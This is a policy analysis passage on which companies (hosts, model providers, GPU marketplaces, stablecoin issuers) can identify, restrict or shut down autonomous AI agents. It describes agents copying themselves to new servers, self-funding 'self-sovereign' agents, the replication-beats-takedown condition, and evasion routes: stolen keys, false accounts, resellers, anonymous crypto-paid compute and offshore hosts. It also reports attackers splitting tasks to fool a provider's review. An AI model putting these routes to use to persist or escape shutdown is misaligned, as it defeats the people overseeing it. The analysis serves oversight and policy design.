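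The rule would have to define authorisation narrowly. If any link to a real person were enough, the unwanted AWS services in Posta's case would satisfy it. An agent with no principal could also pay a stranger to sponsor it, as evaders already pay people to take face checks. But the sponsor would be accountable for the agent, which should make sponsorship cost more than a rented phone number.

Anonymous access works only if the limits apply to the applicant as well as to each account. AWS offers free practice accounts that last eight hours, and *AWS Builder Centre expands with free sandbox workshops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that each user can request one a week. This limits each user to less than 5% of the week, but AWS can enforce the limit only if it recognises returning users. A host that knows nothing about its applicants has to count requests by internet address or a similar identifier,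 which an evader can change.

Limits on network use may matter more than limits on time, because an hour is long enough to send a lot of spam or host a fake login page. A host could block outgoing email and let a temporary program contact only a short list of addresses. If the list excluded model providers, the account would be nearly useless for running an agent that calls its model through an API. This would also stop an honest developer from testing a new chatbot, so the host would have to exempt customers who identify themselves.

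The second and third rules could be combined, so that an agent could use an account anonymously for the first hour but would need a verified principal for anything longer or more expensive. Cloudflare could keep both of its products under this combined rule if it restricted the temporary accounts' network use and Stripe checked its users properly. The rule would barely affect the overnight coding agent. An agent with no principal would have to use a series of one-hour accounts that can't do much, or a false identity.

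### Credentials that tie an agent to a principal

A host can enforce a rule about principals only if the agent has some proof of its authorisation. People in finance have started to call such arrangements "know your agent", after banks' know-your-customer checks. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) describes the underlying idea as delegation, in which software acts while a person or institution remains the legal principal. Gong notes that in conventional finance, an agent must get through account opening and customer checks before it can become a counterparty.

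Kroehl (2026), in *Trust Without Trusting*, describes a system that the author's company, MolTrust, has run since March 2026. Each agent has a secret cryptographic key, and an issuer such as a bank signs a statement of what the holder of that key may do. The statement can cap spending, restrict the agent to certain hours, forbid it to pass its authority on, and give an expiry date. At a hosting company, a credential like this might work as follows:

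1. The developer's bank, which has already verified her identity, signs a statement that the holder of a certain key may open hosting accounts for her, up to $50 a month, until 1 March.
2. The agent shows the statement to the host. The host replies with a random number, and the agent signs it to prove that it holds the key.
3. The host checks both signatures and the date, and asks the bank whether it has withdrawn the statement.
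4. The host opens the account and keeps the bank's reference. If the agent causes trouble, the host suspends it, and investigators can ask the bank who the developer is.

The host never needs a copy of her passport, which makes this safer for her than a document check at every host.

Governments have begun to promote such credentials. According to Kroehl, Singapore's voluntary governance framework for agents, published in January 2026, calls for each agent to carry a verifiable digital identity, with a record of who authorised its actions. In February the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative. Kroehl writes that a related NIST concept paper identifies a common gap, which is that organisations run agents under generic service accounts without giving the agents their own identities or controls. NIST's standards are also voluntary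 unless a law or contract adopts them, so neither the framework nor the initiative obliges a host to ask for a credential.

A valid credential proves that whoever holds the key has the principal's authorisation, but not what kind of software the holder is, or whether it is software at all. A thief who copies the key can use it until the issuer withdraws the credential. The credential also doesn't show whether the principal reviews anything the agent does.

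Applicants who present no credential are harder to deal with. Such an applicant could be an agent with no principal, but nearly all human customers would also lack a credential. If the host lets these applicants use the ordinary form, unauthorised agents will use it too. If the host demands proof of identity from all of them, it is carrying out a general duty to identify customers, with the weaknesses and burdens that involves.

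AWS has a small version of this problem in telling agents from the people they act for. IT-Administrator's *KI-Agenten erhalten Echtzeit-Zugriff auf AWS* reports that AWS counts commands sent through its MCP server separately from those people issue directly, and that customers can restrict the server to reading data. If an agent skipped the server and used its principal's ordinary credentials, AWS would presumably count its commands as the principal's.

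Hosts could still give honest operators a reason to obtain credentials that name them. An agent with a credential might immediately get a higher spending limit and unrestricted network access, while applicants without one would start with a small allowance that grows as they pay their bills. The host then wouldn't have to decide which applicants without credentials were human.

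## Is the model provider a better control point than the host?

In the API setup, the model provider receives the agent's instructions and history at every step and sends back the next action. It can therefore see what the agent decides to do, which a host can't, even if the host knows who authorised the agent. Some of the duties proposed for hosts might therefore work better if they were given to model providers.

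### One step, seen by two companies

Suppose a small business rents a $12 server to run an agent that chases unpaid invoices, and nobody reviews the agent's steps. A client carelessly includes the password to its accounting system in a reply.

1. A timer starts the agent loop, which assembles a prompt from the standing instructions, the history and the new email.
2. The loop sends the prompt to the model provider over an encrypted connection.
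3. The model returns a request to run a command that logs in to the client's system with that password and marks the invoice as approved.
4. The loop runs the command on the rented server, which connects to the client's system.
5. The loop adds the output to the history and sends everything to the model provider again.

| | Host | Model provider |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Whoever rents the server, with billing and login records | Whoever holds the API account, possibly a reseller or the victim of a theft |
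| Prompt | Size and time of an encrypted message | Full text, including instructions and history |
| Tool calls | The connections a command makes | The command before it runs, then the output the loop reports |
| Money | The rent | The model bill, and any payments mentioned in the text |
| Network traffic | Every connection to and from the server | Only the requests that reach the provider |

The host sees two encrypted connections and has no reason to object to either. The model provider can read a plan to use somebody else's password before the agent carries it out. It could block the reply containing that plan and let the ordinary reminders continue.

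The model provider also has better evidence than the host of whether anyone is supervising the agent. If a command's output comes back two seconds after the model asked for the command, nobody had time to read the request. A long gap proves less, because the command itself may have been slow to run.

However, the provider depends on the loop for its information, and a loop can leave things out or divide a task among several companies' models. The provider's records also expire. Ansari found that OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and that customers can get approval to keep their content out of the logs. Google keeps its logs for 90 days, or 60 for certain advanced models. According to Botcrawl, OpenAI says it has less visibility into requests that arrive through other companies' platforms, and may limit what those users can do with its more permissive cybersecurity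 models.

If the model provider closes the account, the agent's loop, files and passwords remain on the server, and the operator can restart the agent with a key from another provider. The agent can't do this itself unless someone configured a second model beforehand, because it can't decide anything without a model. If the host suspends the server, the loop stops, but a copy of the files can run elsewhere.

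The host has a large advantage because it can shut down an agent whichever model the agent uses. In the rented-model setup, there is no model provider to appeal to, and the operator can retrain an open-weight model until it no longer refuses harmful requests. Ansari notes that such retraining removes the controls inside a model but can leave those outside it in place.

### Agents that copy themselves

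*Personality Self-Replicators*, a forum post of March 2026, considers which of these companies could stop an agent that spreads by itself. It points out that an agent like OpenClaw can copy itself without stealing its model's parameters, which is what people concerned about AI self-replication have mostly worried about. Only a few text files, about 50 KB in total, distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another, and anyone can download the rest.

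Even with 1 MB of notes and history, the files would take about a second to upload over a slow home connection of 10 megabits a second. A model with 500 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 1 TB, which would take more than nine days to upload over the same connection.

In the post's harmless example, Alice tells her agent, BobClaw, to copy itself to DigitalOcean, and goes to bed.

1. BobClaw uses her credentials to create a virtual server.
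2. It logs in to the server and downloads OpenClaw.
3. It copies its personality files across.
4. It starts the new copy.

The same steps become a problem when nobody is watching the copy or when the agent is running scams. Agents can also edit their own files, so the author expects the versions that spread best to become the most common, in a kind of evolution.

Getting money is harder for the agent than copying itself. It could start on free hosting or pay with a card its user had given it, but later it would need an income, perhaps from odd jobs, donations or fraud. Some experiments with self-funding agents have earned money, but it is very hard to separate fact from hype, since one of the products on sale is a guide to making money with OpenClaw.

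The author compares the likely harm to that of computer viruses. It would include scams, spam and wasted computing, but would be much less than a model that had escaped with its own parameters might cause. Viruses can still be hard to eradicate. Agencies from eight countries took down the Emotet malware in 2021, and it was spreading again within a year.

To shut down such an agent, someone first has to notice it, and by default it looks like any other web application that calls a model. The post then goes through the possible interventions:

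- **Hosts** can switch off the server if the agent runs openly on an ordinary host. This gets harder if it hides, or runs on a network of computers that no one company controls.
- **Model providers** can refuse its requests, but the agent can move to another model.
- **Payment companies** can block a card fairly easily. Cryptocurrency is harder, because an agent may be able to switch to new tokens faster than anyone can shut down the old ones.
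- **Security researchers** can look for flaws that disable a whole family of agents, though developers patch those flaws quickly.

The author recommends that hosts prepare to detect servers that frequently call model providers. The evidence on network traffic suggests that this would also flag many chatbots.

To work, each copy of BobClaw needs access to a model as well as the copied files. If BobClaw gives its copies Alice's API key, her model provider can stop all of them with one ban, however many hosts they run on. A host can stop only the copies on its own servers. To survive the ban, the copies would need separate accounts or stolen keys.

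One commenter who used OpenClaw for research found it passive because it constantly asked for permission. The best models were also expensive, and he thought they would refuse to help even if he deliberately set up an agent to perpetuate itself. He expected this to change once open-weight models matched Claude Opus 4.6, then one of the strongest models, which he thought would take six to nine months (September to December 2026).

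Another commenter doubted that agents could get past CAPTCHAs and signup forms, and thought their failed attempts would give defenders plenty of warning. That objection is weaker now, because in June Cloudflare began offering agents temporary accounts that require no signup. A third thought that an agent would struggle to launder cryptocurrency, because anyone can trace the payments. On the other side, a commenter argued that model providers have no way to shut down an agent that falls back on an open-weight model.

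The author largely accepted the point about open-weight models. In March these models were still poor at long tasks, so the few companies selling better ones would have a lot of power over the first autonomous agents. But the author doubted that providers could easily detect these agents among the tens of trillions of tokens they process each day. The author put the chance of serious harm in 2026 below 20%, not counting scams that people start.

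There is a strong case that an agent could copy itself, since every step is routine server administration, but a much weaker one that it could support itself. Model providers' ability to contain it depends on how well they catch misuse and how long their models stay better than the alternatives.

### What model providers have caught

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code for espionage. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful.

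Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the campaign's tactical work. In one sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. At its peak, the campaign made several requests a second, more than a person could have reviewed.

The attackers told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Their software also split each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or checking a password, that each looked legitimate on its own. So even a company that reads every prompt can miss their purpose. The activity went on long enough that Anthropic eventually detected it, and the company spent the next ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts and notifying affected organisations.

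A host might have noticed the network scanning, since the attackers mostly used common open-source tools. It would have had trouble distinguishing the scanning from a security firm's normal work, though. Anthropic had the prompts, which showed what the attackers were trying to do. But it acted only after some of the break-ins had succeeded, and it could see only the part of the operation that used Claude.

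Anthropic has also studied 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, or about 16 a week. The study included only cases with enough detail to analyse, so the total number of bans was higher. It can't show how many attackers Anthropic missed.

Some harmful uses barely show up in the text. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a network of dating apps on which Claude played most of the supposed singles and sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. The instructions read like instructions for an ordinary role-play app, and no single conversation showed that users were paying to talk to software they took for people.

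### Thousands of false accounts

Model providers have struggled with false accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and it accuses several Chinese AI companies of using false accounts for distillation, or training one model on another's answers. The daily averages in the table are calculated from Anthropic's totals.

| Accused company | Period | Accounts | Exchanges | Daily average per account |
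|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | Up to February 2026 | About 24,000 | Over 16 million | Unknown |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | Almost 25,000 | Over 28.8 million | About 26 |
| Moonshot | Ten days in 2026 | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | About 6 |
| Zhipu | Ten days in June 2026 | 273 | About 771,000 | About 282 |

The first row comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The second comes from a letter to two US senators, which eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* reports on. The other two come from Anthropic's September report. Anthropic competes with these companies and supports export controls against China, so it has a stake in these claims. Fortune (2026) reported the February claims as allegations.

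The Moonshot accounts averaged about six requests a day. An OpenClaw agent that wakes every 30 minutes makes at least 48, so a per-account limit low enough to restrict this network would also restrict ordinary agents.

Anthropic found the February networks by comparing accounts. Some shared payment methods or sent requests at coordinated times, and variations of one prompt could arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. A single unattended agent using one false account produces no such pattern. The provider would have to detect it from its behavior, as with GTG-1002.

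Bans didn't end the campaigns either. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it links to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges from Alibaba between May and July 2026.

### Identity checks for stronger models

Anthropic now demands proof of identity when it sees signs of trouble, such as resale or use from an unsupported country, and bans accounts that don't provide it. It rejects photocopies, screenshots and digital IDs. A contractor, Persona, holds the ID document and selfie that users submit.

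OpenAI has moved towards checking individuals. An analyst told IT Brew (2025) that OpenAI's ID check for API customers verified organisations, not their individual users. In February 2026 the company started Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives security researchers capabilities that it withholds from ordinary accounts. The programme began with automated identity checks, and OpenAI later added tiers for people willing to prove more about themselves, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*.

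OpenAI's trusted cyber access programme, now called Daybreak Access, has Blue and Red tiers. Individual applicants must pass a government ID check. Since 1 September 2026 they have also needed a hardware-backed passkey, a login credential stored on a physical device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Members without one revert to standard access. Organisations that apply must also describe their professional use. OpenAI says it doesn't expect these measures to prevent all misuse.

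Anthropic offers one underlying model in two versions. According to Observer, Amazon has sold Claude Fable 5.2 through its cloud since 9 November, while Mythos 5.2, which has different capabilities, is available only through Anthropic's verification programmes.

A model provider can therefore ask for a passport only from customers who want dangerous capabilities. A company that rents out small servers can't separate customers this way, because a harmless agent and a dangerous one can both run on the same kind of $12 machine.

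These checks share the weaknesses of identity checks at hosts. Anthropic describes criminals who sent victims to a lookalike website that relayed a real identity check. When a victim completed the check, the criminals took over the verified session. Anthropic doesn't report that anyone has done this to a model provider. A hardware passkey should at least make a verified account harder to take over later.

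### Stolen and resold access

A verified customer can still lose control of an API key, which works for anyone who has a copy. Customers leave keys in public code, phone apps and containers, where thieves search for them systematically. One operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps to look for keys and other secrets.

Anthropic's September report describes several cases involving stolen keys. Data thieves linked to the ShinyHunters group used one stolen key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. A hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, rotating among them so that the requests blended in with the owners' requests. Another group tricked an AI company's automated test system into handing over its keys, then tried similar attacks on about thirty AI companies in four days.

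In each of these cases, the victim is the customer on record with the model provider, so a stricter identity check on that customer would not have helped. A spending limit or restricting the key to the customer's own servers might have.

Resellers open accounts with false identities and stolen cards and sell the access to people whom the provider won't serve. In February Anthropic described one network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Some sellers also cheat their buyers. One group advertised cheap Claude access, sent the requests to a different model and stole the buyers' Claude logins.

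Anthropic also accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of quietly forwarding some of their customers' requests to Claude. DeepSeek allegedly picked out requests from coding agents such as Claude Code. If so, someone who chose a Chinese model for an agent may have been using Claude without knowing it, through a false account unconnected to them. Anthropic could read the agent's prompts, but closing the account might have broken an innocent person's agent.

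Resale and theft thus hide the customer's identity from the provider much more than they hide what the agent does. The provider can still block a harmful request from a false account. To find the person responsible, it may have to start from the internet address that sent the request, and a host will often know who rented that address. If the request came through a reseller's relay, the address leads only to the reseller.

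### How long the API covers a capability

Open-weight models are a larger gap in model providers' control. An operator can run one on rented GPUs or buy access from any company that offers it over an API. If one company closes the account, the operator can get the same model from another.

How soon this matters depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated the average lag at about three months in October 2025. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put it at four to eight months that December. Both estimates are about a year old, so the gap may have changed.

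If open-weight models lag closed ones by three to eight months, they would match a closed model released in early November 2026 between February and July 2027. Control at the API would then cover only the most recent few months of progress. New closed models would keep bringing new capabilities under that control, but open-weight models would soon have each of them too. By the time a law that took a year to pass was in place, open-weight models would already have the capability that prompted it.

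General test scores may understate how far open-weight models lag as unattended agents, which have to stay on track through hundreds of steps. In March, *Personality Self-Replicators* still judged open-weight models noticeably worse at this. Providers can also extend their control by withholding a capability from the public. Anthropic says it has seen no distillation attempts against its restricted Mythos models.

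Anthropic claims that Alibaba used Claude's answers to help train three generations of its Qwen models. If Anthropic is right, false accounts at model providers are shortening the lag between closed models and open ones, and better checks at the API would slow the spread of capabilities to models that people can run without an API.

The first open-weight model to match a closed one will probably be too large for a single GPU. Control would then pass for a while from the model provider to companies that rent out big GPU servers, which have far fewer customers than companies that rent out small ones. Their control would weaken as models small enough to run on a desktop machine caught up.

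### Which company should have which duty

| Setup | Better view | Better switch |
|---|---|---|
| API setup, operator's own account | Model provider | Model provider |
| API setup, stolen or resold access | Model provider for conduct; host for identity | Host, because the agent may have more keys |
| Rented-model setup | Host, though it sees little | Host |
| Loop at home, model at a provider | Model provider | Model provider |
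| Local setup | Neither | Neither |

Requiring both the model provider and the host to identify their customers would add less protection than it might seem. An agent in the API setup normally needs an account at each company, so a refusal by either one stops it. If a false identity had a 50% chance of passing each check, and the results were independent, only 25% would pass both. But a forged passport that fools one company will probably fool the other, and every honest customer would have to go through two checks. The host's check matters most when the agent runs on stolen API keys, because it then needs an account only at the host.

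A rule that customers must declare unattended agents would suit the model provider better than the host. Customers can lie to either company, but the provider could check the declaration against the prompts and the speed of the replies. If the agent runs on rented GPUs, customers would have to declare it to the host, which has much less evidence to check.

A duty to respond would add the most if it covered both the model provider and the host, because each has information that the other lacks. The model provider could close the account and send the host the IP address and times of the harmful requests. The host could match these to a customer, suspend the server and preserve its disk. Anthropic already voluntarily shares technical indicators with cloud companies. Amazon both rents out servers and sells access to Claude, so it may not need to ask another company, although contracts or privacy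 law might stop it from combining the two sets of records.

Such a duty would need a standard for how much evidence the model provider must send the host. If a notice without evidence were enough, a false alarm could shut down a server that also runs an honest customer's website. But if the host could demand the prompts, it would receive private text that customers had never agreed to share with it.

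## How much would leak through resellers and anonymous compute markets?

A host that receives a warning about an agent's server may look up its customer and find another hosting business. Many companies rent servers from a large cloud provider and rent them out under their own names, so the provider never deals with the person who runs the agent. In some newer markets, strangers rent out their own machines and take payment in cryptocurrency.

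### Where the customer's name gets lost

Suppose a cloud company verifies every customer.

1. A small hosting business rents 50 servers. The cloud company checks the business's registration and its director's passport, and both are genuine.
2. The business advertises the servers on its own website at a slightly higher price.
3. Someone orders one, gives an email address and pays in bitcoin.
4. An agent on that server starts guessing passwords at a hospital. The hospital looks up the internet address, which belongs to the cloud company.
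5. The cloud company finds the hosting business in its records. The hosting business finds an email address.

A cloud company that has identified a reseller has met its identification duty, even if it doesn't know who the reseller's customers are. Servers resold this way are easy to find. BitLaunch, for example, has sold servers at DigitalOcean, Vultr and Linode to customers who pay in cryptocurrency. A cloud company may not even know that a customer is a reseller, since a customer with 50 servers could equally be running a large web shop.

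GPU marketplaces add more intermediaries between the customer and the machine. On Vast.ai, people and companies rent out their own machines, and Cantech's *Why GPU Cloud Pricing Is So Confusing in 2026* (2026) notes that prices vary by owner. Other marketplaces sell capacity from ordinary clouds. GPU.net, for example, advertises 121,000 GPUs from 42 providers. *ClusterMAX 2.0*, by Nanos, Nishball and Patel, found that a machine GPU.net listed only as "North America" was in the Montreal data centre of another cloud, Hyperstack. Hyperstack's records presumably named GPU.net or some other intermediary as the customer. A duty to identify customers would work better on the marketplace, which takes the order, than on the machine's owner.

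Stolen cloud accounts hide the user because, as with stolen API keys, the customer on record is the victim. In 2023, Unit 42 described thieves who scanned public code on GitHub for AWS keys and began using them within five minutes of the keys being posted. It counted 474 machines that appeared to be mining cryptocurrency for the group. A mining operation soon runs up an alarming bill, but a thief who added one $12 server to a large company's account might go unnoticed for months.

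### Akash and io.net

Decentralised compute networks are marketplaces in which a blockchain, a shared public ledger, handles part of the trade. On Akash, the customer submits a program and a description of the machine it needs. Independent hardware owners bid for the job, the customer accepts a bid, and the program runs on the winner's machine until the customer stops paying. Most owners have been businesses, but according to *Q1 2026 Report* (Javed, 2026), Akash has also begun signing up people with a suitable graphics card at home.

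Akash Network lets customers log in with a GitHub account, an email address or a cryptocurrency wallet, and pay by card, in USDC (a digital token worth one dollar) or in its own token, AKT. Someone who logs in and pays with a wallet needn't give a name. Akash advertises that it won't remove customers from its platform. Its website could still turn people away. The owner of a machine can also stop a job running on it, but the customer could then accept a bid from another owner.

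Customers don't seem to pay extra for this privacy.

| Seller | Price of one H100 per hour | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Vast.ai, according to Cantech | $1.38 to $1.87 | June 2026 |
| Clore.ai | From $1.89 | April 2026 |
| io.net | $2.10 to $3.50 | April 2026 |
| Akash | $2.73 | November 2026 |
| DigitalOcean, as part of an eight-GPU server | $4.41 | November 2026 |

The Clore.ai price comes from *Rent H100*, which lists bitcoin, stablecoins (tokens tied to a currency such as the dollar) and the company's own token as payment options. The io.net range comes from its *H100 GPU Cloud* (2026). Akash Network's *GPU Rental Pricing* also lists the RTX 3090, a consumer card with 24 GB of memory, at $0.16 an hour, or about $117 a month. Runpod charges $197 a month for a card with the same amount of memory.

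However, a listed price doesn't guarantee that a machine is available. In *Akash Network*, a review from the same series as the GPU.net test, Nanos and colleagues couldn't get an H100 or H200. They then tried for an RTX 4090, a consumer card, and gave up after waiting a few hours for a bid.

Akash is also very small. Javed reports $5 million in spending on computing over the network's whole history. CoreWeave, a large GPU cloud, had revenue of $2.58 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites sold out capacity* (2026), or about $5 million every four hours. Counts of Akash's capacity vary, perhaps because they use different methods. Akash Network showed 645 GPUs and 73 active providers in November 2024, and later claimed more than 1,000 GPUs for 2025. A private blog, indiebuidl's *Akash Network AKT* (2026), found only 249 GPUs in June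 2026, of which 119 were in use. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, cites figures from the research firm Messari that show new rentals rising 27% in the first quarter of 2026 while revenue from them fell 45%.

io.net's numbers are larger but no clearer. Its homepage, *The Intelligent Stack for Powering AI*, in September 2025 promised over 30,000 verified GPUs and elsewhere on the same page counted 5,671 active ones. A company press release in The Green Sheet's *New io.net platform allows AI agents to purchase their own computing power* (2026) put the figure at over 10,000 in March.

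### How an agent pays

The x402 protocol, which the cryptocurrency company Coinbase started, lets a program pay for something over the web without a billing account. As Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *SoK*, the program requests a service, the server answers with the web's long-standing code 402 ("Payment Required") and machine-readable instructions, and the program pays and repeats the request. At io.net, an agent that is short of credit gets a bill in USDC, which it must pay to the exact cent in a single transfer. In early 2026 some early adopters were using x402, but it was not yet a formal standard. Cloudflare has joined Coinbase in setting up a foundation for it (*Launching the x402 Foundation with Coinbase, and support for x402 transactions*).

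Despite the press release's title, an agent needs an API key before it can use io.net, and the company's documentation, *Agent Cloud*, tells the user to get one from an account dashboard. After that, an agent with funds can rent machines and extend the rental by itself. io.net could therefore apply a refusal duty when it opens the account, but x402 also works for sellers that don't use accounts. Gong notes that in blockchain finance, software can already control an address and transact from it directly.

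### The self-sovereign agent

An agent that could earn the money for these payments wouldn't need a person to keep it running. Qu, Zhao and colleagues call such a system a self-sovereign agent and define four levels (*Self-Sovereign Agent*, 2026).

- **Level 1.** The agent uses tools, but a human sponsor supplies the accounts and money. Shutting down the program or cancelling the credentials ends it.
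- **Level 2.** The agent earns at least as much as it spends. It still depends on one host, which can stop it however much money it has.
- **Level 3.** The agent rents new servers and copies itself to them, so that losing one doesn't matter.
- **Level 4.** The agent also changes its methods and code when platforms block it or its income dries up.

For Level 2, expected revenue must cover the cost of the model, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. The paper cites one commercial model that costs about a dollar an hour to run. An agent that used it for five minutes in every half hour would pay about $122 a month for the model and $12 for a small server, so it would need to earn roughly $4.40 a day.

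For Level 3, new copies must appear faster than hosts remove the old ones:

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

For the number of copies to grow when hosts find and remove each one after ten days on average, each copy must start more than one working successor in that time. If removal takes one day on average, each copy must do this within a day, and pay for a new server and perhaps a new false identity each time. But the agent can choose where its copies go, and a single host that never removes anything would give it a place where the takedown rate is close to zero.

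People have demonstrated most of the parts separately.

| Part | What someone has demonstrated | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Earning | An agent published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, by its builder's account | Steady profit after costs |
| Holding funds | Truth Terminal, a chatbot, had a cryptocurrency wallet | Little; holding a key is easy for software |
| Buying computing | An agent on Akash replaced failed services by accepting bids itself | Doing so with money it had earned |
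| Replicating | Programs on a blockchain test network sold images and made copies of themselves | A language-model agent that pays for its own copies over a long period |

The agent on Akash, AkashGuard, won third place at a hackathon in February 2026. Javed reports that it checks running services every 30 seconds. If it is more than 70% confident that it has diagnosed a fault, it closes the deployment, opens another and accepts an owner's bid. This is close to the replication step at Level 3, though a person provided the account and the funds.

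*Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain* (2024) counted 225 self-replicating blockchain programs on a test network. The programs contained no language model and the network's currency has no value, so they show only that the accounting can work.

Nobody appears to have put all four parts together in an agent that lasted. Qu and colleagues acknowledge this and report, on earning, that the best agents completed only 2.5% of the projects in a test based on real freelance work. Those were 2025 agents, and much stronger models have come out since. ITWeb describes the remaining gap as four purchasing decisions. That seems too simple, because a company can buy a wallet, a payment system and a server for its agent, but it can't buy customers for it. The same article notes that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 earned nothing, held no funds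 and bought no computing.

Developers may also deliberately keep ways to stop their agents. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes a prototype agent whose identity is a key on a public blockchain, and lists extensions that would let it earn money, guard its own key and create child agents. The extensions look manageable individually, but together they would remove the ways a single operator can now stop the agent, so the paper recommends adding a vote-to-pause mechanism before the earning and replication features. *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) attributes the difficulty of overriding such agents to the infrastructure they run on. A fairly ordinary agent could become hard to stop if it held its own keys and ran on a network that no single company controls.

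### Does the cost of computing limit them?

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argues in his newsletter Hyperdimensional that self-sovereign agents are inevitable. They need abilities that companies want in their products anyway, and some well-resourced people have told him that they intend to release such agents. He thinks no regulation, including a ban on open-weight models, would prevent this.

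Ball sees the cost of computing as one limit that comes from the technology itself. Most software costs almost nothing to copy and run, but a leading language model needs a lot of computing, which someone has to pay for. He expects agents to compete for online odd jobs until the pay barely covers their costs, and many to turn to crime, which can pay better. He is unsure how many could support themselves.

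The people Ball has met are good evidence that somebody will try. Whether the agents survive for long depends largely on the cost Ball identifies. Qu and colleagues expect infrastructure to get cheaper, but GPU rental prices have recently risen. In August 2026, CoreWeave's chief executive said that prices for its newest chips were setting new highs and that older ones were renting at prices last seen years ago. An agent could still do more work per dollar if model efficiency improved faster than GPU prices rose.

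Two things weaken the limit. An agent on stolen accounts doesn't pay for its computing, so the price matters less as agents get better at breaking into systems. The bill also depends on the size of the model. A 30-billion-parameter model on a $117 card needs far less money to run than a trillion-parameter one on eight H100s at about $25,750 a month.

Customer checks could raise an agent's costs even if they can't keep every agent out. Qu and colleagues similarly argue that central control affects how common such agents are, not whether they exist.

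### Why market share misleads

A government might announce that hosts with 90% of the country's computing capacity now verify their customers. That figure says very little about whether one agent can find a server. If one seller in ten doesn't check, and an agent applies to sellers at random, its chance of finding at least one in 22 attempts is

1 − 0.9^22 ≈ 90%.

It could do better by searching the web, where people maintain lists of hosts that don't ask for identification.

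An operator with ten thousand agents has a harder problem, at least if the agents run their own models. At six agents per GPU, the operator needs about 1,667 GPUs. The table compares various needs with the capacity that was idle on Akash alone.

| Operator | Needs | Idle on Akash |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, API setup | 2 processors | About 16,700 processors (November 2024) |
| One agent, rented-model setup | 1 GPU | 130 GPUs (June 2026) |
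| 10,000 agents, API setup | 20,000 processors | About 16,700 processors (November 2024) |
| 10,000 agents, rented-model setup | 1,667 GPUs | 130 GPUs (June 2026) |

In the API setup, Akash alone could have hosted more than 8,000 agent loops in 2024, though it may have fewer processors now. The operator would need model access for all of them, and thousands of accounts at a model provider are easier to spot than one. In the rented-model setup, the idle GPUs would support about 780 agents if every card were large enough and every owner made a bid. The operator would have to buy from many sellers and compete with ordinary customers. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reported early in the year that on-demand GPUs of every type were sold out.

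Even for large operators, the share of compute that is unverified matters less than the amount. If the whole market had a million GPUs, the unverified tenth would be 100,000, sixty times what this operator needs. A better measure of a rule's success would be how many servers an unverified customer can rent in a week, and at what price. If checks made unverified servers ten times as expensive, one API-setup agent would pay $120 a month for its server instead of $12, which is still affordable. An operator renting ten thousand of these servers would pay over $1 million more a month.

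### Making the chain answer for its customers

Cloud companies could require resellers by contract to identify their customers, as the 2024 Commerce proposal would have required for foreign resellers. Honest resellers could comply, since they already take orders and payments. But a dishonest reseller can sign the contract and ignore it, and the cloud company finds out only when it asks for a customer's name after something has gone wrong.

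Making large clouds liable for their resellers would give them a reason to identify problem resellers earlier. A cloud company could occasionally buy a server from each reseller anonymously, much as Nanos and colleagues did at GPU.net, to see whether the seller asked for identification and whose data centre the machine was in. If the company faced a fine whenever it kept supplying a reseller that had failed such a test, it would probably drop the worst ones quickly. It might also drop small, honest resellers that brought in too little money to justify the risk. Liability would work for supply chains that begin at a large cloud, such as BitLaunch's, but not for graphics cards rented out from people's homes.

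Cryptocurrency exchanges are another place to intervene, because most large economies require them to identify customers who change tokens into ordinary money. That rarely stops an agent that earns tokens and spends them on servers, because it never needs to use an exchange. The owner of the GPUs does, to get dollars for electricity, but identifying the owner doesn't tell the exchange who the agent is.

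The company that issues a stablecoin can freeze the coins in a wallet, although, as Qu and colleagues point out, nobody can disable the wallet itself at the protocol level. Circle, which issues USDC, froze coins at addresses linked to the Tornado Cash mixing service in 2022. The US stablecoin law of 2025 requires issuers to be able to do this when they receive a lawful order. Circle could therefore stop an agent from paying io.net in USDC, but someone would first have to tell it which address belonged to the agent. Clore.ai accepts Bitcoin, which has no issuer that could freeze it.

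### Offshore and sanctioned hosts

Some hosts set up in countries where foreign legal orders have little force, or promise to ask few questions. Njalla, a privacy service started by a founder of The Pirate Bay, has let customers register with only an email or chat address and pay in cryptocurrency. Such hosts have lawful customers, including journalists and dissidents. Registering offshore doesn't put a host's hardware out of legal reach, because the servers may be in another country. Njalla, for example, has rented out servers in Sweden. An agent using an offshore host would run almost as well as on a nearby server.

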